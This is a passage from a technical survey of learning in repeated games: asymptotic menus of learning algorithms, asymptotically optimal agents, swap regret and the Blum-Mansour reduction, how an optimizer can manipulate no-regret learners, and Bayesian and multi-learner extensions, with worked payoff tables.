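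The appendix also considers a learner that changes its action for good once the optimizer makes a certain move. In the Up/Down game, such a learner might play Right until the optimizer departs from Down, then Left forever. The optimizer can surprise it once and collect 3 for Up against Right, but a single round has a share of only 1/T. In the limit, the menu is a triangle with these corners:

| Outcome | Optimizer's payoff | Learner's payoff |
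|---|---|---|
| Down, Right | 2 | 1 |
| Up, Left | 1 | 1 |
| Down, Left | 0 | 0 |

An optimizer facing this menu does best by playing Down and not trying to exploit the learner. The optimizer then earns 2, less than its Stackelberg value of 2.5, and the learner earns 1. However, the learner isn't no-regret, because an opponent could play Up once and then Down forever, leaving the learner with nothing.

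Convergence of menus requires a distance between sets. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance, the smallest d such that every point of either set lies within d of some point of the other. If the menus of A¹, A², A³ and so on converge in this distance, the algorithm is called consistent, and the limit is its asymptotic menu.

The earlier problems go away for a consistent algorithm. Payoffs are linear in φ, so the most an optimizer can earn per round at horizon T converges to the most it can earn from the asymptotic menu. Because this limit exists, there is no need for an upper or lower limit, and the maximum over opponents is taken before the limit, as it should be. The signalling learner's asymptotic menu contains an outcome in which the optimizer wins half the rounds and breaks even in the rest, even though no single opponent sustains that average.

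The learner's payoff takes one more step, because the optimizer may be nearly indifferent between plans that treat the learner very differently. Let V_L(T, ε) be the most the learner gets from any plan that comes within ε per round of the optimizer's best. The learner's long-run payoff is then

lim as ε → 0 of (liminf over T of V_L(T, ε)).

The order of the limits matters here too. If ε went to zero first, a difference of one unit over the whole game could decide which plan the optimizer follows. With the limits in the stated order, the learner's payoff is the highest it can get among the menu outcomes that maximize the optimizer's payoff. This breaks ties in the learner's favor, so the payoff isn't a worst case over ties.

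### Which sets can be menus

A learner can't offer just any menu. If it could, as *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) points out, it would offer only its favourite outcome and the optimizer would have to accept it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove exactly which sets are possible. A closed, convex set M of outcomes is the asymptotic menu of some learning algorithm if and only if

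for every optimizer mix x there is a learner mix y with x ⊗ y in M.

One direction is easy to prove. If an optimizer plays the same mix x in every round, the average outcome is x ⊗ y whatever the learner does, where y is the learner's average mix. The menu must therefore contain an outcome of this form for every x.

The first step in proving the other direction is to find an algorithm whose menu lies inside M. This step uses Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem, which covers repeated games where each round yields a list of numbers instead of a single payoff. If, for every mixed strategy the opponent might play, the player has a reply that puts the expected list in a given closed convex set, then the player can steer the long-run average into that set whatever the opponent does. Here the list is the table x_t ⊗ y_t.

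That algorithm's menu may be smaller than M, so the proof then enlarges it:

1. In an opening of o(T) rounds, the optimizer uses its moves to tell the learner which outcome in M it wants.
2. Both players follow a fixed schedule that leads to this outcome and never takes the running average outside M.
3. If the optimizer departs from the schedule, the learner uses the original algorithm for the rest of the game.

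After a departure, the overall average is a mixture of two outcomes in M, and M is convex, so the optimizer can't move the average outside M.

The theorem also shows which benchmarks a learner can enforce. Suppose the learner knows the optimizer's payoffs and wants to hold the optimizer's average payoff to at most b. The outcomes that satisfy this bound form a closed convex set, and the theorem's condition requires that the learner can hold every fixed mix x to b or less. This is possible exactly when b is at least the optimizer's security value. In the Up/Down game that value is 1, and the stubborn player who always chooses Left achieves it.

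A learner in that game can also guarantee itself its security value of 0.5, but no learning algorithm can provide both guarantees. If the optimizer plays Up a quarter of the time, the learner has to play Left at least 62.5% of the time to keep the optimizer's average down to 1. The learner's own average is then at most 0.44, so no reply to that mix satisfies both guarantees.

The simple condition works only for a single learner. Collina and colleagues find that it is neither necessary nor sufficient when several learners face one optimizer and can't share random numbers. Learners can coordinate over time, so the condition isn't necessary. For example, two learners who both play their first action in odd rounds and their second in even rounds produce a correlated average that they couldn't achieve by mixing independently in a single round. A different condition carries over to several learners.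 For every linear inequality that all outcomes in the target set satisfy, the learners need independent mixes that satisfy it against every move of the optimizer. With one learner, the two conditions are equivalent.

### Algorithms without a single menu

Some algorithms are not consistent. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give the example of a learner that runs multiplicative weights when T is even and plays one fixed action when T is odd. If the fixed action is Left in the Up/Down game, the optimizer can average close to 2.5 at long even horizons but gets only 1 at odd horizons. The menus alternate between two sets and never converge.

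An inconsistent algorithm still has asymptotic menus in a looser sense. The paper proves that every algorithm has an infinite sequence of horizons along which its menus converge. Different sequences may have different limits, so an inconsistent algorithm has a collection of asymptotic menus. On a cautious reading, it is unexploitable only if every menu in the collection is unexploitable. The learner in the example fails this test by the standard of the Nash payoff, however well it does when T is odd.

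Each of these limits is also the ordinary asymptotic menu of some consistent algorithm. That algorithm uses only the horizons along which the menus converge. In a game of T rounds, it runs the member for the longest of these horizons that fits, then the member for the longest that fits in the remaining rounds, and so on. Members with short horizons take up a vanishing share of the rounds as T grows. In the example, this amounts to treating an odd horizon as an even one with a round left over.

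Learners with no swap regret are always consistent, because they all share one menu, which *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) calls the "minimal core" of no-regret learning. In 2024, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that multiplicative weights is consistent for some learner payoffs, but left the general question open. An optimizer may not be able to reach the same outcome in a game twice as long by doubling the length of each phase of its plan, because the scores double while the learning rate falls only by a factor of √2. The learner then favours the leading action more strongly and may respond differently when two actions are nearly tied. Multiplicative weights, the best-known learning rule in the field, may therefore lack a single asymptotic menu in some games, though nobody seems to expect this. Statements about its collection of menus hold whether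 or not it is consistent.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

A menu covers everything an optimizer might do. A learner may instead face one particular opponent whose strategy it doesn't know. An early mistake can then fix the learner's average forever, as with the first-move opponents whom no learner can handle. One response is to disregard past mistakes and ask only whether the learner eventually does as well as possible from where it is.

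Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, make this precise for an agent in an unknown environment. In each round the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. An opponent's strategy and the rules of the game together form such an environment. Let h_t be the history before round t. The value V(h_t) of a policy is a weighted average of the rewards it can expect from then on, with weights given by a discount function. Let V*(h_t) be the highest value that any policy could have after the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every one of them,

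V*(h_t) − V(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over rounds 1 to n tends to zero as n grows. Such an agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of rounds in which it makes them tends to zero.

Both definitions measure V* from the agent's own history, so an agent can count as optimal because it is trapped. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent has walked into a "hell" with no way out, where every policy does equally badly. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes the agent in the trap as "(finally) acting optimally". Against the first-move opponents, every learner is asymptotically optimal from the second round on, although each learner has a policy regret of at least T/2 against one of them.

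Even this forgiving standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic agent is strongly optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", since each one would pull its value clearly below 1/2. Now suppose a second environment is identical until that point, but afterwards, once the agent has made a long enough run of "down", every further "down" gives a reward of 1. The agent never makes the run, so it never learns of the reward. Its value stays at or below 1/2, while the best policy's value is at least 3/4.

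They also prove that a computable deterministic agent can't even be weakly optimal. An environment that simulates the agent can give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the agent is about to take. A predictable player loses every round of matching pennies for the same reason. A weakly optimal agent does exist for geometric discounting, in which each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, but no program can implement it exactly.

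With some other discount functions, not even an incomputable deterministic agent succeeds. If round k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the weight that remains at round t lies beyond round 2t. The number of future rounds that matter to the agent therefore grows in proportion to the number it has played, and a thorough test of any alternative takes a fixed share of all its rounds. Because the agent has to keep making such tests, its average shortfall never converges to zero.

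Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that these impossibility results cover only deterministic policies. An agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t explores about 14 times on average in the first million rounds, but it never stops exploring permanently, and no environment can predict when it will explore. Leike proves that Thompson sampling, a standard randomized method, is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected difference between V* and V goes to zero. A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The result holds for any countable class of environments that includes the true one, with no condition on the discount function.

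*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) obtains the strong version for all computable environments, including random ones. Its agent needs a bounded horizon, meaning that it doesn't become ever more farsighted. The agent explores through "expeditions" of every length, each designed to reveal as much as possible about the environment, and is more likely to take the next step of an expedition when it expects to learn more from it. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of exploring falls to zero. Small problems don't require any of this. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes an agent that eventually acts optimally at every step if it faces a finite class of deterministic environments.

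| Standard, for all computable environments | Deterministic agents | Agents that randomize |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Impossible for computable discount functions | Possible with a bounded horizon |
| In mean | Impossible for computable discount functions | Possible with any discount function |
| Weak | Possible with geometric discounting, but not for a computable agent | Possible with a bounded horizon |

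An agent that meets one of these standards has to keep testing unfamiliar actions, including ones that lead into traps, in case they turn out to be valuable. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the observation that either the agent gets caught in a trap or it isn't asymptotically optimal. This makes the standards unattractive as definitions of unexploitability, because an opponent can ruin the learner by setting a trap and waiting for the learner to try it.

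The standard is more useful for predicting where play will end up. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) let each player use Thompson sampling and treat the others as part of its unknown environment. They construct beliefs that give some weight to every strategy the players might use, and prove that play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by deviating. This equilibrium needn't be good for anyone. For example, it could be one where two players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have provoked each other into permanent defection.

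### Environments that let the learner recover

Asymptotic optimality does lead to low regret if past mistakes stop mattering. Leike calls an environment recoverable if

max over π of | E*[V*(h_t)] − E^π[V*(h_t)] | → 0 as t → ∞.

The first term is the best value available in round t, on average, to an agent that has always followed the optimal policy. The second is the best value available to an agent that has followed some other policy π until then. In a recoverable environment, the difference between them goes to zero as t grows, even for the worst π, so an agent that switches to the optimal policy late enough loses almost no value because of its earlier actions.

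In the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, for example, a learner that has just defected and now wants to cooperate gets 0 instead of 3 for one round, then 3 in every round after that. If the opponent instead answers a single defection by defecting forever, the learner can get at most 1 per round after one mistake, however long it plays.

Whether the environment is recoverable also depends on the discount function. If each round counts for 0.99 times the one before, the current round always has 1% of the remaining weight, and a lost round against tit-for-tat lowers the learner's weighted average payoff by 0.03. That loss never shrinks, so even tit-for-tat isn't recoverable by Leike's definition. For it to be recoverable, the learner's horizon has to grow. With weights of e^(−√t)/√t, one of Leike's examples, the horizon grows roughly like √t, and the loss from a lost round falls to about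 0.015 by round 10,000 and keeps falling.

Leike's theorem then states that a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has o(T) regret in any recoverable environment, if the discount function is well behaved. Regret here compares the policy's total reward with that of the best policy, which acts in the environment from the start and so creates its own history. This is policy regret with every possible policy as a reference agent, a standard that no learner can meet in general. The theorem holds because an asymptotically optimal policy eventually does nearly as well as possible from its current position, and in a recoverable environment that position is nearly as good as the one the best policy would have reached. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in these environments.

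A well-behaved discount function gives every round some weight, never gives a later round more weight than an earlier one, and has a horizon that grows more slowly than t. Without the first condition, the policy could waste rounds with zero weight, and without the last, it could explore in a fixed share of all rounds.

The limit on the horizon excludes some opponents who set no trap. For example, the longer the learner has played one action, the longer a partner who uses fictitious play takes to follow the learner to a new one. Suppose each player earns 2 per round when both play the old action, 3 when both play the new one, and nothing when their actions differ. If the learner's horizon is much shorter than the partner's delay, the learner counts as asymptotically optimal when it keeps playing the old action, even though its regret grows by about 1 per round.

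Low regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality in mean. Leike's example is a choice between one action that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives reward 0. A policy that picks the worse action in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does so only 20 times in the first million rounds, so its regret over that period is 20. But with geometric discounting, its value is below the optimal value by at least a fixed amount in each of those infinitely many rounds, so the gap doesn't converge to zero.

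## Swap regret and learners that cannot be manipulated

A mean-based learner can have no external regret and still give the optimizer more than its Stackelberg value, because losses in one stretch of the game can cancel missed gains in another. Swap regret prevents this by judging each of the learner's actions separately, over the rounds in which the learner played it:

SwapRegret(T) = max over π of Σ_t Σ_b y_t(b) · [u_L(x_t, π(b)) − u_L(x_t, b)].

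Here π assigns each action a replacement, which may be the action itself. If π must assign the same replacement to every action, the formula gives external regret. A no-swap-regret learner keeps its swap regret at o(T) whatever the optimizer does.

Six rounds of rock-paper-scissors are enough to separate the two kinds of regret.

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Learner plays | Learner's payoff | Best replacement | Payoff with replacement |
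|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Rock | Paper | 2 | Paper | 2 |
| 3–4 | Paper | Rock | −2 | Scissors | 2 |
| 5–6 | Scissors | Scissors | 0 | Rock | 2 |

Any single action would have won twice, lost twice and tied twice, for a total of 0. The learner also got 0, so its external regret is 0. But with a separate replacement for each action, it would have earned 6, so its swap regret is 6, or 1 per round. The mean-based learner in the three-action game, which also had no external regret, had a swap regret of 4,500.

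### From no regret to no swap regret

In 2005 Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. As Hartline explains it, a learner with k actions runs k copies of the algorithm, and the copy for action a looks for the best replacement for a. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each copy a recommends a mixed strategy q_a.
2. The learner finds a mixed strategy y for which y(b) = Σ_a y(a)·q_a(b) for every action b, and plays it.
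3. The learner multiplies the round's payoffs by y(a) and reports the result to copy a.

Suppose the copy for Left recommends Left with probability 0.9, and the copy for Right recommends Left with probability 0.3. The learner then plays Left with probability 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. If Left's payoff is 1, the copy for Left records that payoff as 0.75 and the copy for Right records it as 0.25.

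Because of the condition in step 2, playing y is the same as picking a copy with probabilities y and following its recommendation, so the copies' earnings add up to the learner's. Each copy has low external regret on its own share of the game, so no replacement for its action would have earned much more there. The learner's swap regret is therefore at most the sum of the k copies' external regrets.

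The k copies share the T rounds. If the shares are equal, each copy has regret of order √(T/k), so the sum is of order √(kT), compared with k√T if each copy had regret of order √T. Hartline gives the resulting bound on swap regret per round as 2√(k ln k / T) for payoffs between 0 and 1. A learner with ten actions needs about 3,700 rounds to guarantee an external regret of 0.05 per round, and about 37,000 to guarantee the same level of swap regret.

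That factor of k is a serious drawback for a learner with a huge number of actions. Dagan and others in 2023, and Peng and Rubinstein in 2024, found reductions that avoid it. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, these reductions make it possible to minimize swap regret in any online learning problem where external regret can be minimized. With k actions, the number of rounds needed to bring swap regret down to ε per round grows only as a power of ln k, but the exponent grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. The older reduction is still better when there are few actions or ε is very small.

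### Why the optimizer can't beat its Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer earns at most VT + o(T) against a no-swap-regret learner, where V is its Stackelberg value. The proof sorts the rounds by the learner's action. Let n_b be the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays b, and let x^b be the optimizer's average strategy in those rounds. Let r_b be how much more per round the best replacement for b would have earned there. Then

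SwapRegret(T) = Σ_b n_b r_b.

If r_b is 0, b is a best response to x^b, so the learner could have replied with b if the optimizer had committed to x^b in a single game. Since the Stackelberg value V assumes that the learner breaks ties in the optimizer's favour, the optimizer's average payoff over the rounds in this group is at most V.

If r_b is small but positive, b is only close to a best response. Hartline shows that the group then pays at most V + C·r_b per round, where C depends on the payoffs but not on T. The most the optimizer can earn from b, when b is within r of a best response, is the solution of a linear program. Raising r loosens the program's constraints, and the solution rises at a limited rate. An action that is never a best response always has an r_b above some positive minimum, so a large enough C covers it as well. Adding up the groups gives

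optimizer's total ≤ Σ_b n_b (V + C·r_b) = VT + C · SwapRegret(T),

and the last term is o(T).

Deng and colleagues instead divide the swap regret by the smallest positive r_b to argue that the learner rarely plays an action that isn't an exact best response to its group. But the smallest r_b can shrink as T grows, and the learner may then play such actions in most rounds. Hartline's argument avoids this problem and reaches the same conclusion.

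In the three-action game, V is 0 and C is 2. If the optimizer plays Bottom with probability q while the learner plays Right, the optimizer gets 4q − 2 and the learner would gain 2q − 1 by switching to Mid. The other two columns never give the optimizer more than 0. The optimizer's total is therefore at most twice the learner's swap regret. It reached this bound against the mean-based learner, getting 9,000 units when the learner's swap regret was 4,500. Against a learner with Hartline's swap-regret bound, the optimizer could expect at most about 1,450 units over the same 10,000 rounds.

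The Blum-Mansour learner resists the optimizer's plan because its copy for Right gives little weight to rounds in which the learner rarely plays Right. These include the first half of the game, when Mid does badly. When the learner starts playing Right against Bottom, that copy soon favors Mid. In other games C can be very large, so the optimizer's average payoff may take a long time to fall to V.

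### Why nothing weaker is enough

A learner with high swap regret cannot hold every optimizer to its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a learner's swap regret is R on some sequence of play, there is a game in which the optimizer earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the same number of rounds.

The trick is to pay the optimizer half of what the learner would gain from the swap. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the best swap replaces rock with scissors and scissors with rock, and leaves paper alone. With the learner's payoffs unchanged, this gives the following game, in which the optimizer's payoff comes first:

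| | Learner: Rock | Learner: Paper | Learner: Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer: Rock | −½, 0 | 0, 1 | ½, −1 |
| Optimizer: Paper | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Optimizer: Scissors | −½, 1 | 0, −1 | ½, 0 |

If the learner answers the sequence from the earlier example in the same way, the optimizer earns 0 over the first two rounds, 2 over the next two and 1 over the last two, for a total of 3, which is half the swap regret of 6. But the optimizer can't earn more than 0 by committing to a strategy, because it earns more than 0 only when the learner could gain by swapping its action for another, and a learner that best-responds can't.

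Mansour and colleagues start from a sequence of payoffs for the learner's N actions, so they have to construct the optimizer's actions themselves. They use 2^N actions (1,024 when N is 10), one for each way of assigning a payoff of 1 or −1 to every learner action. Mixtures of these can reproduce any payoffs between −1 and 1, and the game doesn't grow with T, as it would if they added one action per round.

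The theorem assumes that past payoffs fully determine the learner's next mixed strategy, and that the learner sees what each of its actions would have earned. It guarantees the surplus for infinitely many values of T but not for all of them, because a learner may have high swap regret only at some horizons. It also guarantees exploitability only for some optimizer payoffs. Against a particular optimizer, a learner with high swap regret may be safe or even better off, like the agent who gained from the free-fall contract. The result therefore matters most for a learner that doesn't know the optimizer's payoffs.

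Whether a learner counts as manipulable also depends on the benchmark. Collina and colleagues call a learner non-manipulable if, for every optimizer payoff, changing strategies over time earns the optimizer asymptotically no more per round than the best fixed strategy. The stubborn player who always chooses Left in the Up/Down game is non-manipulable, because nothing the optimizer does affects its later moves. But its swap regret is T if the optimizer always plays Down. Non-manipulability therefore guarantees no swap regret only if the learner is also no-regret. Against a no-regret learner, an optimizer with a fixed strategy earns at most about the Stackelberg value per round, so any surplus above that value comes from changing strategies. Among no-regret learners, the non-manipulable ones are exactly those with no swap regret.

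### One menu for all no-swap-regret learners

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that all no-swap-regret algorithms have the same asymptotic menu, the set of long-run average outcomes that an optimizer can cause. This menu consists of every outcome x ⊗ b in which b is a best response to x, and all mixtures of these outcomes.

Grouping the rounds by the learner's action, as before, shows that no other outcome is possible in the long run. Each action is almost a best response to the optimizer's average strategy in the rounds where the learner played it, so the overall average is close to a mixture of outcomes of the required form.

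The optimizer can get arbitrarily close to each x ⊗ b against any no-regret learner the same way it approaches its Stackelberg value. It plays x in every round, shifted slightly if another action ties with b. The shift works as long as b isn't weakly dominated. Menus are closed and convex, so they also contain the limits and mixtures of these outcomes.

The menu of every no-regret algorithm therefore contains the no-swap-regret menu, and may contain more.

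In the Up/Down game, the shared menu has four corners:

| Optimizer's strategy, learner's reply | Optimizer's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 1 | 1 |
| Down, Right | 2 | 1 |
| Half Up and half Down, Left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half Up and half Down, Right | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Since the learner has only two actions here, every no-regret algorithm has this menu. In the three-action game, a mean-based learner's menu is larger. It includes an outcome that earns the optimizer 0.9 per round, with 50% of the rounds on Top and Left, 5% on Bottom and Left, and 45% on Bottom and Right.

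The optimizer's payoff is a linear function of the outcome, so it is highest at a corner of the menu. Every corner of the no-swap-regret menu comes from a fixed strategy, apart from a slight shift where there is a tie, so the optimizer has no reason to do anything more complicated. It also has no reason to prefer facing one no-swap-regret algorithm over another, because they all share this menu, though some may take longer to approach it.

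### Learners with private information

In a Bayesian game, the learner draws a private type, such as the buyer's value in the repeated auction, at random before each round. The learner may choose a different action for each type, while the optimizer knows only how likely each type is. The Stackelberg value here is the most the optimizer can get by committing to one mixed strategy against all types.

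Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type isn't enough to protect a learner. The following game, with two equally likely types, illustrates the problem. Type 1 chooses between A and B, type 2 chooses between C and D, and the optimizer's payoff is listed first.

| | Type 1: A | Type 1: B | Type 2: C | Type 2: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
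| Down | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose the optimizer commits to playing Down with probability q. If q is at most 1/11, the types choose A and C, and the optimizer averages 0.5. If q is between 1/11 and 1/2, they choose A and D, and the optimizer averages q. If q is above 1/2, they choose B and D, and the optimizer averages q/2. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.5.

Suppose the learner runs multiplicative weights separately for each type. Each type has two actions, so each algorithm has no swap regret. The optimizer plays Up for the first half of the game and Down for the second half. Type 1 keeps choosing A because A's early lead lasts until the end. Type 2 starts with C but switches to D just 5% of the game into the second half. The optimizer averages 0.5 from type 1 and 0.95 from type 2, or 0.725 overall.

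For type 1, the rounds form a single group in which the optimizer plays Up and Down equally often. For type 2, they form two groups, one in which the optimizer mostly plays Up and one in which it always plays Down. Each type plays a best response within each of its own groups, but the optimizer has in effect made a different commitment to each type, which it couldn't do with a single fixed strategy.

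Mansour and colleagues introduce *polytope swap regret*, which evaluates whole plans instead, such as "A for type 1 and D for type 2". In this example, the learner follows that plan in the last 45% of the rounds. It is type 1 in half of those rounds, and choosing B instead of A would have earned it 1 more in each of them. The polytope swap regret is therefore 0.225 per round, the same as the optimizer's surplus.

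Polytope swap regret is named after the shape of the learner's set of possible choices. This set is a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and its corners are the pure plans. A mixed choice can correspond to several mixtures of plans. If each type flips a fair coin, the learner may be mixing "A and C" with "B and D", or "A and D" with "B and C". Replacing "A and D" would change the learner's payoff only in the second case. Polytope swap regret uses the description that gives the learner the least regret.

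Mansour and colleagues prove that a learner with low polytope swap regret limits the optimizer to its Stackelberg value, up to o(T). Their method runs an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm with plans as its actions, which is practical only when there are few types. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of types, and three actions and ten types already give 59,049 plans. They conjecture that this exponential growth is unavoidable for polytope swap regret.

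They couldn't show that low polytope swap regret is also necessary. They proved that low *linear* swap regret, which allows only replacement rules that are linear functions of the learner's choice, is necessary but not sufficient. Rubinstein and Zhao later proved that low polytope swap regret is necessary in Bayesian games if the optimizer may have more actions than in the games where the learner had high regret, and that the result fails without this allowance.

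### Games with several moves

Extensive-form games, in which players move in sequence, raise the same difficulty. In poker, for example, a mixed strategy for a whole hand can correspond to many different mixtures of complete plans. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* introduces profile swap regret, which covers both extensive-form and Bayesian games.

Profile swap regret starts from the average outcome φ. There may be many ways to write φ as a mixture of outcomes x_k ⊗ y_k with weights λ_k. In each of them, one can ask how much the learner would gain by replacing every y_k with a best response to x_k. Profile swap regret is the smallest answer, multiplied by the number of rounds:

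T · min over mixtures of Σ_k λ_k [max over y′ of u_L(x_k, y′) − u_L(x_k, y_k)].

If it is zero, the average outcome is a mixture of outcomes in which the learner best-responds, and each of these gives the optimizer at most its Stackelberg value. In the proof for ordinary games, the mixture came from sorting the rounds by the learner's action. Here the parts of the mixture needn't correspond to any actual set of rounds.

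In these games, a learner that sees the optimizer's actions is non-manipulable if and only if its profile swap regret is sublinear. If the learner sees only what its own choices would have earned, the right condition uses polytope swap regret instead.

Even in Bayesian games, calculating the profile swap regret of a given record of play is NP-hard, so probably no fast method exists. A learner can still keep it low with an efficient algorithm that uses Blackwell approachability to steer the average outcome toward the set where profile swap regret is zero, without calculating the regret. The optimizer's surplus over the Stackelberg value is then at most of order √(dT), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the players' choices. Earlier algorithms with such a guarantee worked by minimizing stronger kinds of swap regret, which researchers believe cannot be done efficiently.

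### Several learners at once

With more than one learner, the optimizer is no longer certain to earn even its Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives two examples in which the optimizer has only one action and two learners try to coordinate. One learner chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right.

| Learners' actions | Payoff to each learner | Optimizer's payoff, game 1 | Optimizer's payoff, game 2 |
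|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom, Left | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Bottom, Right | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The usual way to extend the Stackelberg value is to assume that the learners respond to a commitment by playing the Nash equilibrium that is best for the optimizer. In game 1 this equilibrium is Bottom and Right, so the value is 1. But if the learners start with Top and Left, they have no regret if they stay there forever, and the optimizer gets 0.

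This does not depend on the optimistic choice of equilibrium. In game 2, every Nash equilibrium among the learners gives the optimizer 0, but D'Andrea's learners hold it to −1/3 by cycling through Top and Left, Bottom and Right, and Bottom and Left. Neither learner has any swap regret, because neither would have earned more by replacing either of its actions. The example relies on convenient choices in rounds where the learning rule leaves the learners free to choose.

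Their cycle is a *correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which a player who learns only its own action has no reason to choose a different one. Unlike in a mixed Nash equilibrium, the players' choices needn't be independent. When all the players have no swap regret, their long-run frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

D'Andrea therefore defines the correlated Stackelberg value as the most the optimizer can get by committing to a mixed strategy when the learners reply with whichever correlated equilibrium is worst for the optimizer. This value is 0 in game 1 and −1/3 in game 2, the same as what the optimizer got. D'Andrea proves that an optimizer that keeps playing its best commitment can get within any ε of this value against learners with no swap regret.

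The correlated Stackelberg value is only a lower bound on the optimizer's payoff, and the upper bound for a single learner does not extend to multiple learners. Collina and colleagues describe two learners who each earn 1 for matching the optimizer's choice of 0 or 1. The optimizer earns 1 when the learners choose differently. Both learners use the Blum-Mansour reduction with the same settings, so they always have the same probability p of playing 1 and choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability reaches its maximum of 1/2 when p = 1/2.

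An optimizer that alternates between 0 and 1 keeps p close to one half and earns almost 0.5 per round. If it tosses a fair coin every round, chance produces a run of extra 0s or 1s, and both learners drift in that direction together. Other fixed mixes do no better in the long run. Collina and colleagues prove that alternation has an advantage of at least about a hundred-thousandth of a unit per round, which doesn't vanish as T grows. The actual advantage over the coin is about 0.015 by a rough calculation. Low swap regret doesn't prevent this because neither learner's payoff depends on the other's action, while the optimizer's payoff depends on both learners' actions together.

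If the learners could share private random numbers, they could act as a single player with no swap regret. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that don't need this. Their target is the set of outcomes in which the optimizer plays some mix and the learners reply with a Nash equilibrium among themselves, together with all mixtures of these outcomes. The learners keep a running total of the difference between the outcomes that have occurred and points in the target set. Each round then has three steps:

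1. The learners imagine a game in which they keep their own payoffs, but the optimizer earns more the further it pushes the outcome in the direction of the running total.
2. They all compute the same Nash equilibrium of this game and play their parts in it.
3. After the real optimizer moves, they add to the running total the difference between the actual outcome and the equilibrium outcome, which is in the target set.

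In the equilibrium, the imaginary optimizer already pushes as hard as it can in that direction, so the real one can't push further. The size of the running total is therefore at most √(2T) after T rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the average outcome is within about 0.014 of the target set.

Adding a signalling stage, like the one used to build single-learner menus, makes every outcome in the target set available to the optimizer. The corners of the set then correspond to fixed strategies, so the learners are jointly non-manipulable, and each has no swap regret.

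The learners must all follow the procedure and know one another's payoffs, but they need not know the optimizer's. To protect a learner if others stop following the procedure, Collina and colleagues have each learner occasionally choose an action at random and check whether its payoffs match the procedure's predictions. With 10,000 rounds, it chooses at random a tenth of the time. If the mismatch grows too large, the learner switches permanently to a bandit version of the Blum-Mansour reduction. It still has no swap regret, but the joint guarantee no longer applies.

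Computing a Nash equilibrium in every round is also slow in large games, and Collina and colleagues show that learners can't avoid this difficulty in general. They take any two-player game between the learners and add an optimizer that can bet on either learner's gain from switching to a particular action. The optimizer sees the learners' mixed strategies before it bets, so it profits whenever they are not in equilibrium. Learners who hold its average profit close to zero must therefore come close to a Nash equilibrium in some round. If they could do this quickly in every game, they would provide a fast way to find approximate Nash equilibria, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists.

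## Rules that avoid dominated actions and dominated algorithms

A learner with no swap regret is safe from manipulation, but it may need many more rounds or much more computation than an ordinary no-regret learner. A weaker and more obvious standard is that a learner shouldn't choose an option if another is better whatever the opponent does. There are several ways to define this standard precisely.

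Suppose the learner in the Up/Down game has an extra action, Middle, which earns 0.4 in both rows and so does worse than a coin flip between Left and Right. One requirement is that the learner never play Middle, since doing so means a sure loss relative to the coin flip, the kind of loss that betting arguments for rationality rely on. Another is that the learner's choice between Left and Right not change when Middle is added or removed. A third is that no other rule do at least as well as the learner's against every optimizer and clearly better against some. A learner can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

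### Adding and removing dominated options

Regret is measured against the available options, so adding an option can change which choice has the least regret. In the table below, a player picks one option without knowing whether the opponent will play Up or Down. An option's maximum regret is the most it can fall short of the best available option.

| Option | Payoff against Up | Payoff against Down | Maximum regret, only A and B available | Maximum regret, A, B and C available |
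|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 5 | – | 4 |

A player who minimizes maximum regret picks A from the first menu and B from the second, even though no one picks C. This reversal requires an option like C that is the best reply to something the opponent might play. Adding an option D, with a payoff of 3 against Up and −1 against Down, changes neither choice, because A always has a higher payoff than D.

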